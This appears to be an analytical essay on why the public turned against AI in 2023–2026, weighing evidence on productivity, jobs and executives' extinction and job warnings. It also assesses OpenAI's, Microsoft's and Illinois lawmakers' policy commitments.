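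The task that AI speeds up may also be a small part of the job. If a task takes up a share *s* of someone's time and AI makes it *k* times as fast, the whole job takes 1 − *s* + *s*/*k* of the time it took before. If a programmer spends 30 percent of her time writing code and AI doubles her coding speed, her job takes 1 − 0.3 + 0.3/2 = 0.85 of the original time, a saving of 15 percent.

Some of that saving can disappear elsewhere in the firm. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, found in 2025 that teams with high AI use completed 98 percent more code changes but took 91 percent longer to review them. If reviewing took up 10 percent of the programmer's time, the longer reviews would take another 9 percent and reduce her saving from 15 percent to about 6. Codreanu and colleagues found a similar bottleneck in science, where AI can suggest an experiment in seconds but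 someone still has to run it. About 41 percent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 percent said it had shrunk.

Yotzov and colleagues measured productivity as sales per employee, which can miss improvements in individual work. An accountant who finishes her reports by Thursday and checks them more carefully on Friday has become more productive in the ordinary sense, but if her firm's sales and staff numbers stay the same, an executive would correctly answer "no impact". In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), eight in ten respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, yet most organizations had still not turned such improvements into financial results.

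New technology can also take years to pay off because firms have to reorganize around it. Factory owners gained little from electricity while they just replaced one big steam engine with one big motor. The large gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask whether AI will be like the light bulb, which raised productivity once, or like the dynamo and the microscope, which kept leading to new inventions.

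The analogy is easy to abuse, since an optimist can explain any disappointing number by saying the gains will come later. In *How many Years Does It Take for AI Adopting Firms to Realize Productivity Effects?*, a preliminary study of South Korean firms, Nam (2025) looked for delayed gains. Firms that adopted AI were more productive than others, but the difference became statistically insignificant after Nam accounted for other features of the firms, so it may be that good firms are quicker to adopt AI.

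US national figures look more encouraging. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade, and argued that the benefits of AI were starting to appear. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics noted that output in information and communication technology had risen while employment there fell, and concluded that AI was making "a large contribution to productivity growth" (Ma 2026). These figures are consistent with a large effect from AI but do not prove it, because one good year can have other causes, such as companies' recovery from overhiring during the pandemic.

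### Has AI cost people their jobs?

Brown's evidence of AI's success is that the sector produced more with fewer people, which is also the outcome most Americans fear. Such job losses were still hard to find across the economy. More than 90 percent of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not changed how many people they employed over the past three years. The average effect in the United States was a 0.09 percent fall in employment, or fewer than one job in a thousand.

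Executives expected larger cuts over the next three years, averaging 0.7 percent across the four countries, or about 1.75 million jobs, and 1.2 percent in the United States. Even if everyone affected stayed unemployed, unemployment would rise by well under the two points that *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* treats as the trigger for a real backlash. The forecast excludes new companies, which might hire people.

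Past forecasts of workforce cuts have been too high. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce their organization's workforce within a year. A year later, only about half that share reported a reduction. The share expecting cuts in the following year still rose to 39 percent.

Young workers have more reason to worry. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records from the company ADP to compare jobs in which AI can do much of the work with jobs in which it can't. By their estimate, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 16 percent relative to the less exposed ones. For example, if young people's employment grew by 5 percent in the less exposed occupations and fell by 12 percent in the most exposed ones, the relative decline would be about 16 percent.

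The three economists compared workers within the same firm, so a general hiring freeze can't explain the result. But the data would look much the same if firms everywhere wanted fewer junior programmers for some other reason, such as higher interest rates. In a March 2026 study, Anthropic's economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. Anthropic has an interest in reassuring findings like this one, but the study also found signs that young people were getting hired less often in exposed occupations. That second result was barely distinguishable from chance.

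Slower hiring would explain how graduates can struggle while few people lose their jobs. British executives who expected cuts told Yotzov and colleagues that about two-thirds would come from hiring fewer people. Layoff figures don't include jobs that companies never advertised. Gen Z's anger about AI makes more sense if young people are the ones who can't get hired.

Employees in the American part of the study were more hopeful. They expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent over three years, while American executives expected the 1.2 percent cut. Many of these employees presumably share the public's expectation that AI will reduce jobs overall, but think the losses will happen at other companies. Executives decide how many people to hire, so their forecast is probably more accurate.

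### Would proof of higher productivity win people over?

Better productivity figures could increase public hostility to AI, although the article implies the opposite by treating weak figures as a reason for that hostility. Sales per employee rise when a company sells more, but also when it sells the same amount with fewer employees. Executives in the four countries expected AI to raise output by 0.8 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent, so about half of the productivity gain they forecast would come from employing fewer people. That would confirm the fears of people who already believe that AI enriches others.

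Some of the savings reported in *The GenAI Divide* also came at other people's expense. Companies saved \$2 million to \$10 million a year by ending contracts with outside firms for customer service and document processing, and cut their spending on creative agencies by 30 percent. A company that saves money this way can truthfully say it laid off almost nobody, because the people who used to answer its phones worked for another firm.

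Workers who keep their jobs don't necessarily share in the gains. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in occupations where chatbots are useful and found that AI saved users about 3 percent of their working time but had almost no effect on their pay or hours by 2024.

People also gain from AI outside work, which the company surveys don't measure. Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated the value of generative AI to American users from how much money people would want to give it up for a month. The average was \$98, or about \$97 billion a year for 82 million users, although most paid little or nothing for it. By that measure, the average user gains far more than the roughly \$10 a month that data centers may add to a household's electricity bill in PJM's region. But about half of American adults don't use chatbots, and their bills may rise by the same amount.

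## Did AI companies' own warnings turn people against them?

The New Republic argued that AI leaders such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei helped create the public's hostility by alternately predicting human extinction and mass job loss. Both men did give such warnings. Experiments show that reading about AI's dangers makes people more worried about them, but most of the effects are small, and the experiments don't show that warnings make people dislike the companies.

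### What the two executives said

In a 2015 blog post, written before he co-founded OpenAI and had any AI to sell, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, a column from April 2026, quotes this and several later statements. In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025, Altman compared the effort to build superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs.

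Amodei's best-known warning is about jobs. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (May 28, 2025), he said that within one to five years, unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent and half of entry-level office jobs could disappear because of AI. He told companies and the government to stop "sugar-coating" this, and said the producers of AI "have a duty to be honest about what's coming". In April 2026 he again spoke of a "serious employment crisis", according to Axios, just after Anthropic unveiled a model so powerful that it gave access to only a few partners.

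Amodei has also criticized other people's warnings. In a 38-page essay on AI's risks, published in January 2026, he wrote that "humanity needs to wake up". But SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) reports that he also attacked the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 in the essay for its exaggerated language.

The New Republic left out the executives' optimistic forecasts. Amodei has written a major essay on AI's benefits as well as the one on its risks (Fortune, 2026). Altman wrote one about a "gentle singularity", in which scientists solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonizing space the next. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, a newsletter post, describes it as a deliberate answer to Amodei's talk of a job apocalypse. The gloomy forecasts may have spread more widely, though. Amodei complains that social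 media clips make him sound excessively gloomy to get clicks.

Both men have since softened their tone on jobs. Ma (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that Amodei now calls AI a multiplier of output and that Altman has similarly changed his message. Their companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Who raised the temperature?

On the day of the firebombing, Altman published a blog post with a photograph of his husband and baby. He wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", but asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". He also said he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* connects this remark with a critical magazine profile of him, so he was referring at least partly to other people's words.

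A week later OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that some of the talk about AI was irresponsible and that such ideas "do have consequences". He complained about both "doomers" and people who promise everyone a beach house, and wanted companies to explain how AI will be good for families (Angelo, 2026). Altman called Amodei's warnings "fear-based marketing". By then the warnings had become a point of competition. OpenAI's chief revenue officer told staff in a memo that Anthropic's story was "built on fear" and that OpenAI's positive message would win.

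Platformer's columnist finds Altman's call for calm hollow because Altman had spent a decade warning about AI. He argues that the people building AI "co-created" the public's disdain by warning that the technology was imminent and dangerous, and that they should not be surprised that people believed them. He discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, but he also quotes warnings from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *Eat Your Words* (2026), the investor and writer Om Malik calls the problem "self-inflicted" and cites a New Yorker piece by Kyle Chayka that also holds Altman at fault.

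Krugman lists the companies' own predictions first among the reasons for the hostility. He thinks executives made them to impress Wall Street and to frighten businesses into adopting AI before their competitors did. Those motives can't explain what Altman wrote in 2015, when he had no AI company to finance. They are a more plausible explanation for the job forecasts of 2025. But Krugman infers them from who stood to gain, and a sincere forecaster with shares in an AI company would have gained just as much.

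Jasmine Sun is more willing to believe that the executives meant what they said. In *AI populism's warning shots*, she argues that their messages were designed for investors and recruits and don't always sound good in public. A programmer may be thrilled to join a company that expects to transform all office work, while a receptionist hears that she will lose her job. One of Bernie Sanders's viral videos against AI consists largely of executives' own statements. Sun respects honesty but thinks that "there are multiple ways to say a true thing", and that people with a frightening message should frame it more carefully. She still thinks some backlash is inevitable once the public understands the threat.

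In August 2026, Amodei rejected a critic's charge that his statements had turned the public against AI, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Amodei was the AI leader Willison quoted describing a decades-old "crisis of trust." Because of that crisis, he expects little from advertising, since most people now find the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive. He wrote that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer."

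Nathaniel Persily also traced Americans' doubts to the past when he said that many don't expect to be among the winners. The article in The Atlantic that quoted him concluded that the industry has misunderstood the problem if it expects new messaging to quell the backlash. A more optimistic message may not help. During a commencement speech in spring 2026, students booed Gloria Caulfield, a real estate executive, for calling AI "the next Industrial Revolution", which she evidently meant as good news.

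### Should popularity decide what executives say?

Amodei's other defense is that honesty is right "on the merits", whatever it does to a company's image. A drug company that hid a side effect might be more popular for a while, but nobody would praise it for doing so. The New Republic itself asked for "genuine transparency" about what AI products can do, which has to include any terrible things they can do.

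On this view, the warnings should be judged by whether they are true. Nobody can check a prediction of extinction in advance, but executives with something to sell are not the only people who think it possible. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16 percent. As evidence that the executives were honest about new risks, Platformer also cites Mythos, Anthropic's April 2026 model, which found security holes in decades-old software. Fortune remarked that month that fear is "pretty effective marketing", but a warning can be good for business and still be sincere and accurate.

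Amodei's job forecast is easier to check because it has a deadline, May 2030. Unemployment was 4.3 percent in March 2026. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) collected predictions from economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median person in every group expected AI to advance substantially by 2030. They also expected the share of people working or looking for work to fall only slightly, about as much as population changes would explain. That share includes unemployed people who are looking for work, so these predictions don't strictly contradict Amodei's. But unemployment near 20 percent would normally make many people stop looking, which would lower the share.

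If the forecast was exaggerated, the right complaint is that Amodei frightened people with something untrue. By the same standard, he was right to soften his tone later if the evidence about jobs had changed, but an approaching share sale would not justify doing so.

### Does the timing fit?

Most of the rise in Pew's measure of concern came between its 2022 and 2023 surveys. Pew ran the first in mid-December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the second around the start of August 2023. Between the two surveys, an open letter in March called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and the extinction statement followed on May 30. This timing fits The New Republic's explanation.

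Several other explanations would also predict this. In those same months, millions of people tried ChatGPT, teachers began finding its work in their students' essays, and Hollywood writers went on strike, partly over AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, suggests that ChatGPT increased interest and investment in AI, which then led to more concern about extinction. If so, ChatGPT could have led to both the executives' statement and the public's worry, and the worry would have grown around the same time even if the public had never heard of the statement.

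Later warnings make a slightly better test because no event as big as ChatGPT's release coincided with them. Pew's overall measure of concern hardly moved in the year after Amodei's May 2025 job forecast. In Quinnipiac's polls, however, the share of adults who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose by 14 points between April 2025 and March 2026. A job warning should affect that belief, but over the same period graduates were struggling to find work and employers were blaming AI for layoffs, so people had other reasons to change their minds.

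The biggest burst of warnings came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. His posts got 142 million views on X within 36 hours, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Many of those views must have been repeats or from abroad, but probably few other warnings about AI have reached so many Americans so quickly. But Quinnipiac found at the end of the month that the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good had hardly changed since March. By 2026 most people had presumably heard that AI might be dangerous, so hearing it again may have had little effect.

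### What happens when people read warnings

In an experiment, researchers can avoid the problem of timing by choosing at random who reads a warning. The two groups should then be alike in every other way, so a difference in their answers must come from the warning or from chance.

The largest of these experiments are in Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three studies between February and June 2024, they surveyed 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 in Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the writing quality similar across groups.

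The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The average would rise by about that much if one reader in four moved up a single point and the rest didn't change their ratings. The headlines had no consistent effect on worries about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Those worries were stronger than worries about catastrophe to begin with, and they remained stronger even among people who had just read the extinction headlines.

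Longer reading may have a stronger effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms affects readers' views, and found that it made little difference. But they also gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks. After reading it, people had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing.

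Hou and colleagues report the strength of their evidence as Bayes factors, which are how many times more probable the results are if opinion changed than if it did not. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society, which is overwhelming, and 37 for safety testing. These figures measure how sure we can be that opinion changed, but they don't directly measure how much it changed. The researchers also compared these readers only with their own earlier answers. Some readers may have guessed from the three alarming articles they were given what answers the researchers expected.

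The packet had no clear effect on beliefs about whether AI would match or replace doctors, teachers and other experts. The evidence also favored no change in how much responsibility for AI's mistakes readers put on the companies that develop or deploy it, as opposed to the user or the AI itself. That is as close as any of these experiments comes to measuring blame for the industry.

The views of a live audience shifted somewhat more than those of people who read headlines. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Greg Kestin and Nate Soares surveyed people at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, gave the talk, and Kestin put counterarguments to him. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to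 56.9 percent. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

People who choose to spend an evening hearing about extinction are not typical, and there was no control group. But if warnings mostly affect people who are new to the idea, they would have had their greatest effect in 2023, when it was new to most people, and much less afterward. Pew's figures fit that pattern, although ChatGPT's arrival would have produced it too.

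Warnings about job losses had only small effects in one experiment. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told 2,440 American adults that AI capable of replacing many workers might arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or gave them no date. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that nearer dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs but hardly changed their views on when job losses would occur or what the government should do.

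Messages about AI and jobs can still affect how people feel about institutions. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy* describes two experiments, with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States, that compared a message about AI replacing workers with one about AI creating jobs. People given the first message were less satisfied with democracy than people given the second. Part of that difference may come from the job-creation message raising satisfaction. But if the result holds, gloomy job forecasts deepen the kind of general distrust that Amodei blames for the industry's troubles.

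Warnings probably account for a minor share of the 14-point rise in Pew's measure. Suppose they reached 60 percent of American adults in the first half of 2023. To explain the whole rise, they would have had to make 23 percent of those people (0.14 ÷ 0.60) mainly concerned and keep them that way until August. Only a third of Soares's audience raised their estimates at all after an hour with him, and a headline on a phone presumably has less effect.

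The experiments could also be missing small effects that accumulate over years as people hear warnings from friends, politicians and headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's results leave open how such warnings affect institutions, including what institutions pay attention to. If an executive's prediction leads newspapers to write about AI and jobs for a month, people in the control group have read about it too, so comparing the groups may not show the effect of that coverage.

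### Jobs, prices, distrust and experience

Fear of job losses is the strongest alternative explanation for the hostility, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the warnings because most of the feared losses haven't happened. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that the average American worker saw a 20 percent chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, while American executives expected AI to cut employment by about 1 percent over three years. Workers can't have learned to expect such losses from employment figures, and confident predictions from people who build AI are one obvious source.

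The change in concern by age also fits both explanations. Concern rose among adults under 30 and fell among people aged 50 to 64, though both groups could hear the same executives. That suggests people's own prospects matter more than the general tone of the warnings. But Amodei's forecast was about entry-level jobs, so younger adults had more reason to worry about it.

Electricity prices rose too late to explain the 2023 jump, because the steepest increases linked to data centers began in 2025. Higher prices may well explain why people with no strong opinion of chatbots oppose a data center. But American power bills can't explain why Italians and Greeks were about as worried about AI as Americans.

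Americans distrusted technology companies before they turned against AI. Krugman cites Pew surveys in which 71 percent of Americans in 2015 said tech companies had a positive effect on the country and 17 percent said negative. That goodwill was gone by 2022, which he attributes to the harm done by social media and to products that got worse. This supports Amodei's account, but in December 2022, when Americans had already lost faith in tech companies, Pew found only 38 percent mainly concerned about AI. The earlier distrust can explain why people were ready to think badly of AI, but not why so many of them began to in 2023.

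Using chatbots seems to make people less hostile, if it has any effect. In Gallup's survey of Gen Z, daily users were much less angry than people who never used AI, and Hartley and colleagues found that workers who used generative AI at work feared job loss as much, on average, as those who didn't. Seeing what other people do with AI may make people more hostile. The technology journalist Nilay Patel, whom Willison quotes, argues that people who run software companies see the world as something to automate, and that everyone else feels flattened by it. He notes that Apple, Google and Amazon have spent more than a decade failing to interest ordinary people in automated homes. If he is right, AI would be unpopular even without warnings about extinction.

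People's own answers support the rival explanations more than the one about extinction warnings. Asked to name the biggest risks of AI, Americans mostly mention damage to human abilities and relationships and a loss of control over their lives, not catastrophes, according to a summary of an 80,000 Hours interview with Eileen Yam of Pew. But people don't always know where their opinions come from, and someone who has heard dark predictions for ten years may express her unease as a worry about her children's homework.

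### Evidence that would separate the causes

Researchers could learn more by interviewing the same people repeatedly and recording which warnings they had heard, whether their bills had risen, and whether anyone close to them had lost work. They could then see which of these came before a change of mind about AI. Polls that question new people each time can't show this, because they measure only the net change in opinion. Even repeated interviews would leave some doubt, since people who already dislike AI are more likely to notice and remember a warning.

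An experiment could deal with that. Researchers could give one set of participants the same job forecast but randomly attribute it to Altman, a university economist or a union leader. Half of each group would also read a plan for helping workers who lost their jobs. A month later, the researchers would ask about AI and about the companies separately, and compare the answers with those of people who had read nothing.

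If the forecast hurt the companies equally whoever made it, its content would be to blame. If it hurt them more coming from Altman, and mostly among people who already distrusted tech companies, then Amodei and his critics would both be partly right, because the warnings would do harm that depended on the older distrust. If adding the plan removed most of the damage, that would support Sun's view that the executives could have told the truth in a better way.

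## Have AI companies kept their promises to the public?

A plan to share AI's gains reassures people only if they trust the company behind it. The New Republic argued that people had little reason to trust AI companies, because they make generous promises in public and then protect their own interests. Its examples were an OpenAI policy paper, Microsoft's pledges on data centers and an Illinois bill on liability. The criticism of OpenAI was fair in April 2026, but by July the company was supporting a stricter law in Illinois. OpenAI's most ambitious proposal, a public wealth fund, was still only being discussed. Microsoft's pledges are more specific, but the article was mostly right that no independent body enforces them.

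### How OpenAI's wealth fund would work

*Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page paper OpenAI published on April 6, proposed a fund that would make long-term investments in AI companies and in other businesses that adopt AI. The fund could pay the returns directly to citizens, so that people who own no shares would be included. Gardels points out in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* that the top 10 percent of Americans own 93 percent of equities.

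The paper leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out together who would pay into the fund. Altman has suggested elsewhere that companies above a certain size hand over shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value every year. If they paid in new shares and the fund kept them all, it would own 1 − 0.975ⁿ of each company after *n* years, or about 5 percent after two years and 22 percent after ten. The companies would keep their cash, and existing shareholders would bear the cost because their stakes would shrink.

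Altman did pursue the idea. Fortune (2026) reported in June that he had been privately pitching a government ownership stake to administration officials for months. A person familiar with the talks told Semafor that Altman had in mind a cross between Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children, and the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays the state's residents a dividend from oil wealth. In July, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported very preliminary conversations about OpenAI possibly giving the government 5 percent of the company. OpenAI wanted other AI companies to give a similar share, but according to Tom's Hardware, Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would. No deal appears to have followed by early December.

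Payments from a 5 percent stake would replace only a small share of the wages Americans could lose to AI. Bernie Sanders introduced a rival bill in June to take 50 percent of the largest AI companies' shares, and his office valued the fund at \$7 trillion, enough to pay every American \$1,000 a year. On the same assumptions, a 5 percent stake would pay each American about \$100 a year, or roughly \$34 billion in total. Prospect, a British magazine, notes that American workers earned almost \$12 trillion in 2024. If AI eliminated 5 percent of that, they would lose \$600 billion a year.

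A government stake could also weaken regulation. Axios observes that the government would have a vested interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. Prospect suggests that the fund may be best understood as a way to fend off regulation, "maybe even as a bribe". Prospect is speculating about motives, but the conflict of interest would exist whatever Altman's motives were. Trump told reporters that sharing AI's success with Americans would make them "like it better".

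### OpenAI's other proposals

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* summarizes the whole paper. Eleven of the ideas, including the fund, are about the economy. OpenAI wants governments to rely less on taxing wages and more on taxing capital and gains from AI. Workers would keep benefits such as healthcare when they change jobs and have a formal say in how employers use AI. The Decoder adds that the paper proposes trials of a four-day week at full pay. Other ideas are affordable access to AI for everyone, more jobs in care and education, help for workers who start businesses, shared research laboratories and faster expansion of the electricity grid.

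One OpenAI proposal resembles the compromise in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*. Cash, training and wage insurance would expand automatically once disruption from AI passed a set threshold. The essay called for AI companies to commit their own profits, whereas OpenAI's version is a public program.

The other nine ideas are about safety. The most capable models would need audits before and after release, and companies would report failures and near-misses to the authorities. Governments and companies would prepare plans to contain a dangerous model. OpenAI also calls for tools to detect misuse, ways to verify what an AI system produced, limits on governments' use of AI, company governance that serves the public interest, public input into how AI systems behave, and an international network of AI institutes.

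OpenAI promised to collect feedback, open a workshop in Washington in May, and fund related research with grants of up to \$100,000 and up to \$1 million in credits for using its models. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) says in an update dated June 9 that the company had received more than 400 responses, had stopped taking new ones, and was reviewing potential grant recipients. These measures fund discussion of the paper's ideas but do not carry out any of them.

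Experts disagreed about how much credit the paper deserved. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, quotes Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser on AI, who said she had already heard all of it at nine AI policy forums the Senate held while she worked there. She said it lacked any real mechanism. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, called OpenAI "the most interested party" in the debate but agreed that governments had fallen behind. Tech Policy Press was harsher, calling the paper a "policymercial" and pointing out that its section on AI-assisted entrepreneurs states no role for state or federal government.

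Anton Leicht accused OpenAI of providing "cover for regulatory nihilism". He argued that changes as large as those OpenAI proposed are politically difficult and won't happen just because a company suggests them, so a company can endorse them without risk and keep operating without new rules. He said OpenAI could prove otherwise by using the industry's lobbying skill and political money to push for the changes.

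Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Goldman that the paper improved on earlier ones and that its ideas on audits and incident reports were good. But the super PAC that OpenAI's president had given millions to was attacking Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, for pushing what Calvin called "the very policies OpenAI is now endorsing". This is better evidence for The New Republic's charge than anything about the wealth fund, because here the promise and the lobbying concern the same policies.

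### What Microsoft promised

Microsoft announced its plan on January 13, after Trump called on technology companies to pay for the higher utility rates that data centers cause, according to CoStar News (2026). Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026) sets out five commitments. The table covers the first four, and the fifth is to support AI training and local nonprofits.

| Subject | Pledge | What outsiders could check |
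|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Pay rates that cover the full cost of serving its data centers, and pay for the grid improvements they need | Rates that state commissions approve |
| Water | Improve water-use intensity by 40 percent by 2030, and return more water to each district than it uses | Figures Microsoft promises to publish for each region |
| Jobs | Train local people to build and run data centers, partly through building trades unions | No numerical target |
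| Taxes | Pay local property taxes in full and not ask towns to lower their rates | Local tax records |

The New Republic wrote that Microsoft had promised to "subsidize utility rates", but Microsoft promised only to cover its own costs so that other customers don't have to. In the earlier example of a utility that builds new plants for a data center, the household's bill would stay at \$150 a month rather than fall.

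The water target is also weaker than it may sound. Intensity measures water use relative to how much work the data centers do, so total use can rise while intensity improves. If Microsoft doubled its computing and used 40 percent less water for each unit of it, it would use 20 percent more water overall. The promise to replenish water is meant to offset such increases. Some replenishment projects, such as repairing leaks in city pipes, help the local supply immediately. Others, such as restoring wetlands, help the wider watershed over a longer period, so they are less useful to a town with an immediate shortage.

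Microsoft's tax pledge covers local property tax and doesn't mention state sales tax exemptions like Virginia's, so the company can keep the pledge and still accept a large tax break from the state.

The article was right that the plan has no independent accountability mechanism. Microsoft names no outside auditor and accepts no penalty if it falls short. The electricity pledge is a partial exception, because a state commission sets the rate and Microsoft must then pay it. In Wisconsin, the company supports a rate that would charge "Very Large Customers" what it costs to serve them. A commission can impose such a rate without the company's consent, so the pledge is mainly a promise not to oppose one. That promise still has some value, because a large customer's lawyers can make a rate case long and expensive.

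Microsoft hoped to put the commitments into practice in the first half of 2026, but there appears to be no independent assessment of the results. The successes cited in its announcement predate the commitments. In Quincy, Washington, where Microsoft opened a data center in 2008 and has since built more than twenty in the area, the share of residents in poverty fell from 29.4 percent in 2013 to 13.1 percent in 2023. The county's property tax revenue more than tripled over two decades. The data centers probably helped, but a small farming town with that many is an unusual case, and its earlier gains don't show whether Microsoft is keeping the promises it made this year.

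### Whom the Illinois bill would have protected

The New Republic described Senate Bill 3444 as a shield for OpenAI against large-scale harms. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, as the bill is titled, is narrower than that description, but it would have protected developers in the worst cases. It applied to any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or more than \$100 million of computing.

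Such a developer would not have been liable for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least \$1 billion in property damage. The model also had to cause or materially enable the harm, either because someone used it to create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or because it acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

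To qualify, the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It also had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a report summarizing its tests, though it could redact trade secrets from both. It didn't have to publish either document if it foresaw no material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

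The bill would mainly have blocked lawsuits for negligence. A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, and reckless if it knows of a serious danger and ignores it. Suppose a developer carelessly skips a test that most of its rivals run, and its model then helps someone make a pathogen that kills 300 people. Under ordinary negligence law, the victims' families could argue in court that the developer should have known better. Under the bill, they would have lost unless they could prove that the developer was reckless or had broken its own protocol.

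The threshold would also have had a perverse result, because a developer whose carelessness injured 99 people could still have been liable but would have been shielded if it had injured one more. A defender of the bill could answer that only huge claims can bankrupt a company, and that the shield gives developers a reason to publish safety plans. But the risk of ruin also gives a company a strong reason to prevent accidents.

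PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, notes that OpenAI had mostly defended itself against restrictive state bills before backing this permissive one. The bill's terms closely match OpenAI's March 2025 proposal to the White House, which asked for relief from state AI laws for companies that voluntarily work with the federal government. Under the Illinois bill, a developer with a suitable safety protocol could qualify for the shield by letting a federal agency test its models or by accepting the European Union's safety requirements. The whole act would have lapsed if the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

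Anthropic opposed the bill. Its representative Cesar Fernandez told Fortune (2026) that transparency laws should keep companies accountable and not give them a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". "All" was an exaggeration, since reckless developers would have remained liable. But the bill required little in return for the protection it offered, since no outsider would have judged whether a developer's safety protocol was any good.

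The bill never got out of committee. Its official history, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate extended the bill's deadline four times, then sent it back on May 22 to the committee where it had started.

### The law Illinois passed instead

On July 6, Governor JB Pritzker signed a different bill, Senate Bill 315. It requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to pay for an independent audit every year, which Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois is the first such audit requirement in the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says that Illinois faced a "fierce tech lobby" that did not include those two companies, and that New York dropped a similar audit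 requirement after months of negotiations and heavy influence from the industry.

OpenAI backed a bill that relied on developers' own reports, then within three months supported one that requires audits. This reversal moved it toward the article's position and was also consistent with the policy paper, which had called for audits of the most capable models.

The law is fairly lenient. The auditors check whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework can pass. Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm, reports that the audit rule starts in 2028 and covers developers with more than \$500 million in annual revenue. Fines go up to \$1 million for a first violation and \$3 million for later ones. For the smallest companies covered, those maximums are about 0.2 and 0.6 percent of annual revenue.

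### Farrow's account of Altman

The New Republic saw OpenAI's conduct as part of a pattern of convenient reversals by Altman that Ronan Farrow had alleged in The New Yorker. Farrow's investigation took a year and a half and came out on April 6, the same day as OpenAI's policy paper. Platformer says one theme of the investigation is how good Altman is at convincing people he is on their side. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI releases policy document focused on financial impacts and risks of AI* (2026), Farrow also reported that several executives connected to OpenAI had raised the idea of replacing Altman with Fidji Simo, another OpenAI executive.

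Altman responded in the blog post he wrote after the firebombing, four days later. He said that he welcomed "good-faith criticism and debate" and that the democratic process must remain "more powerful than companies".

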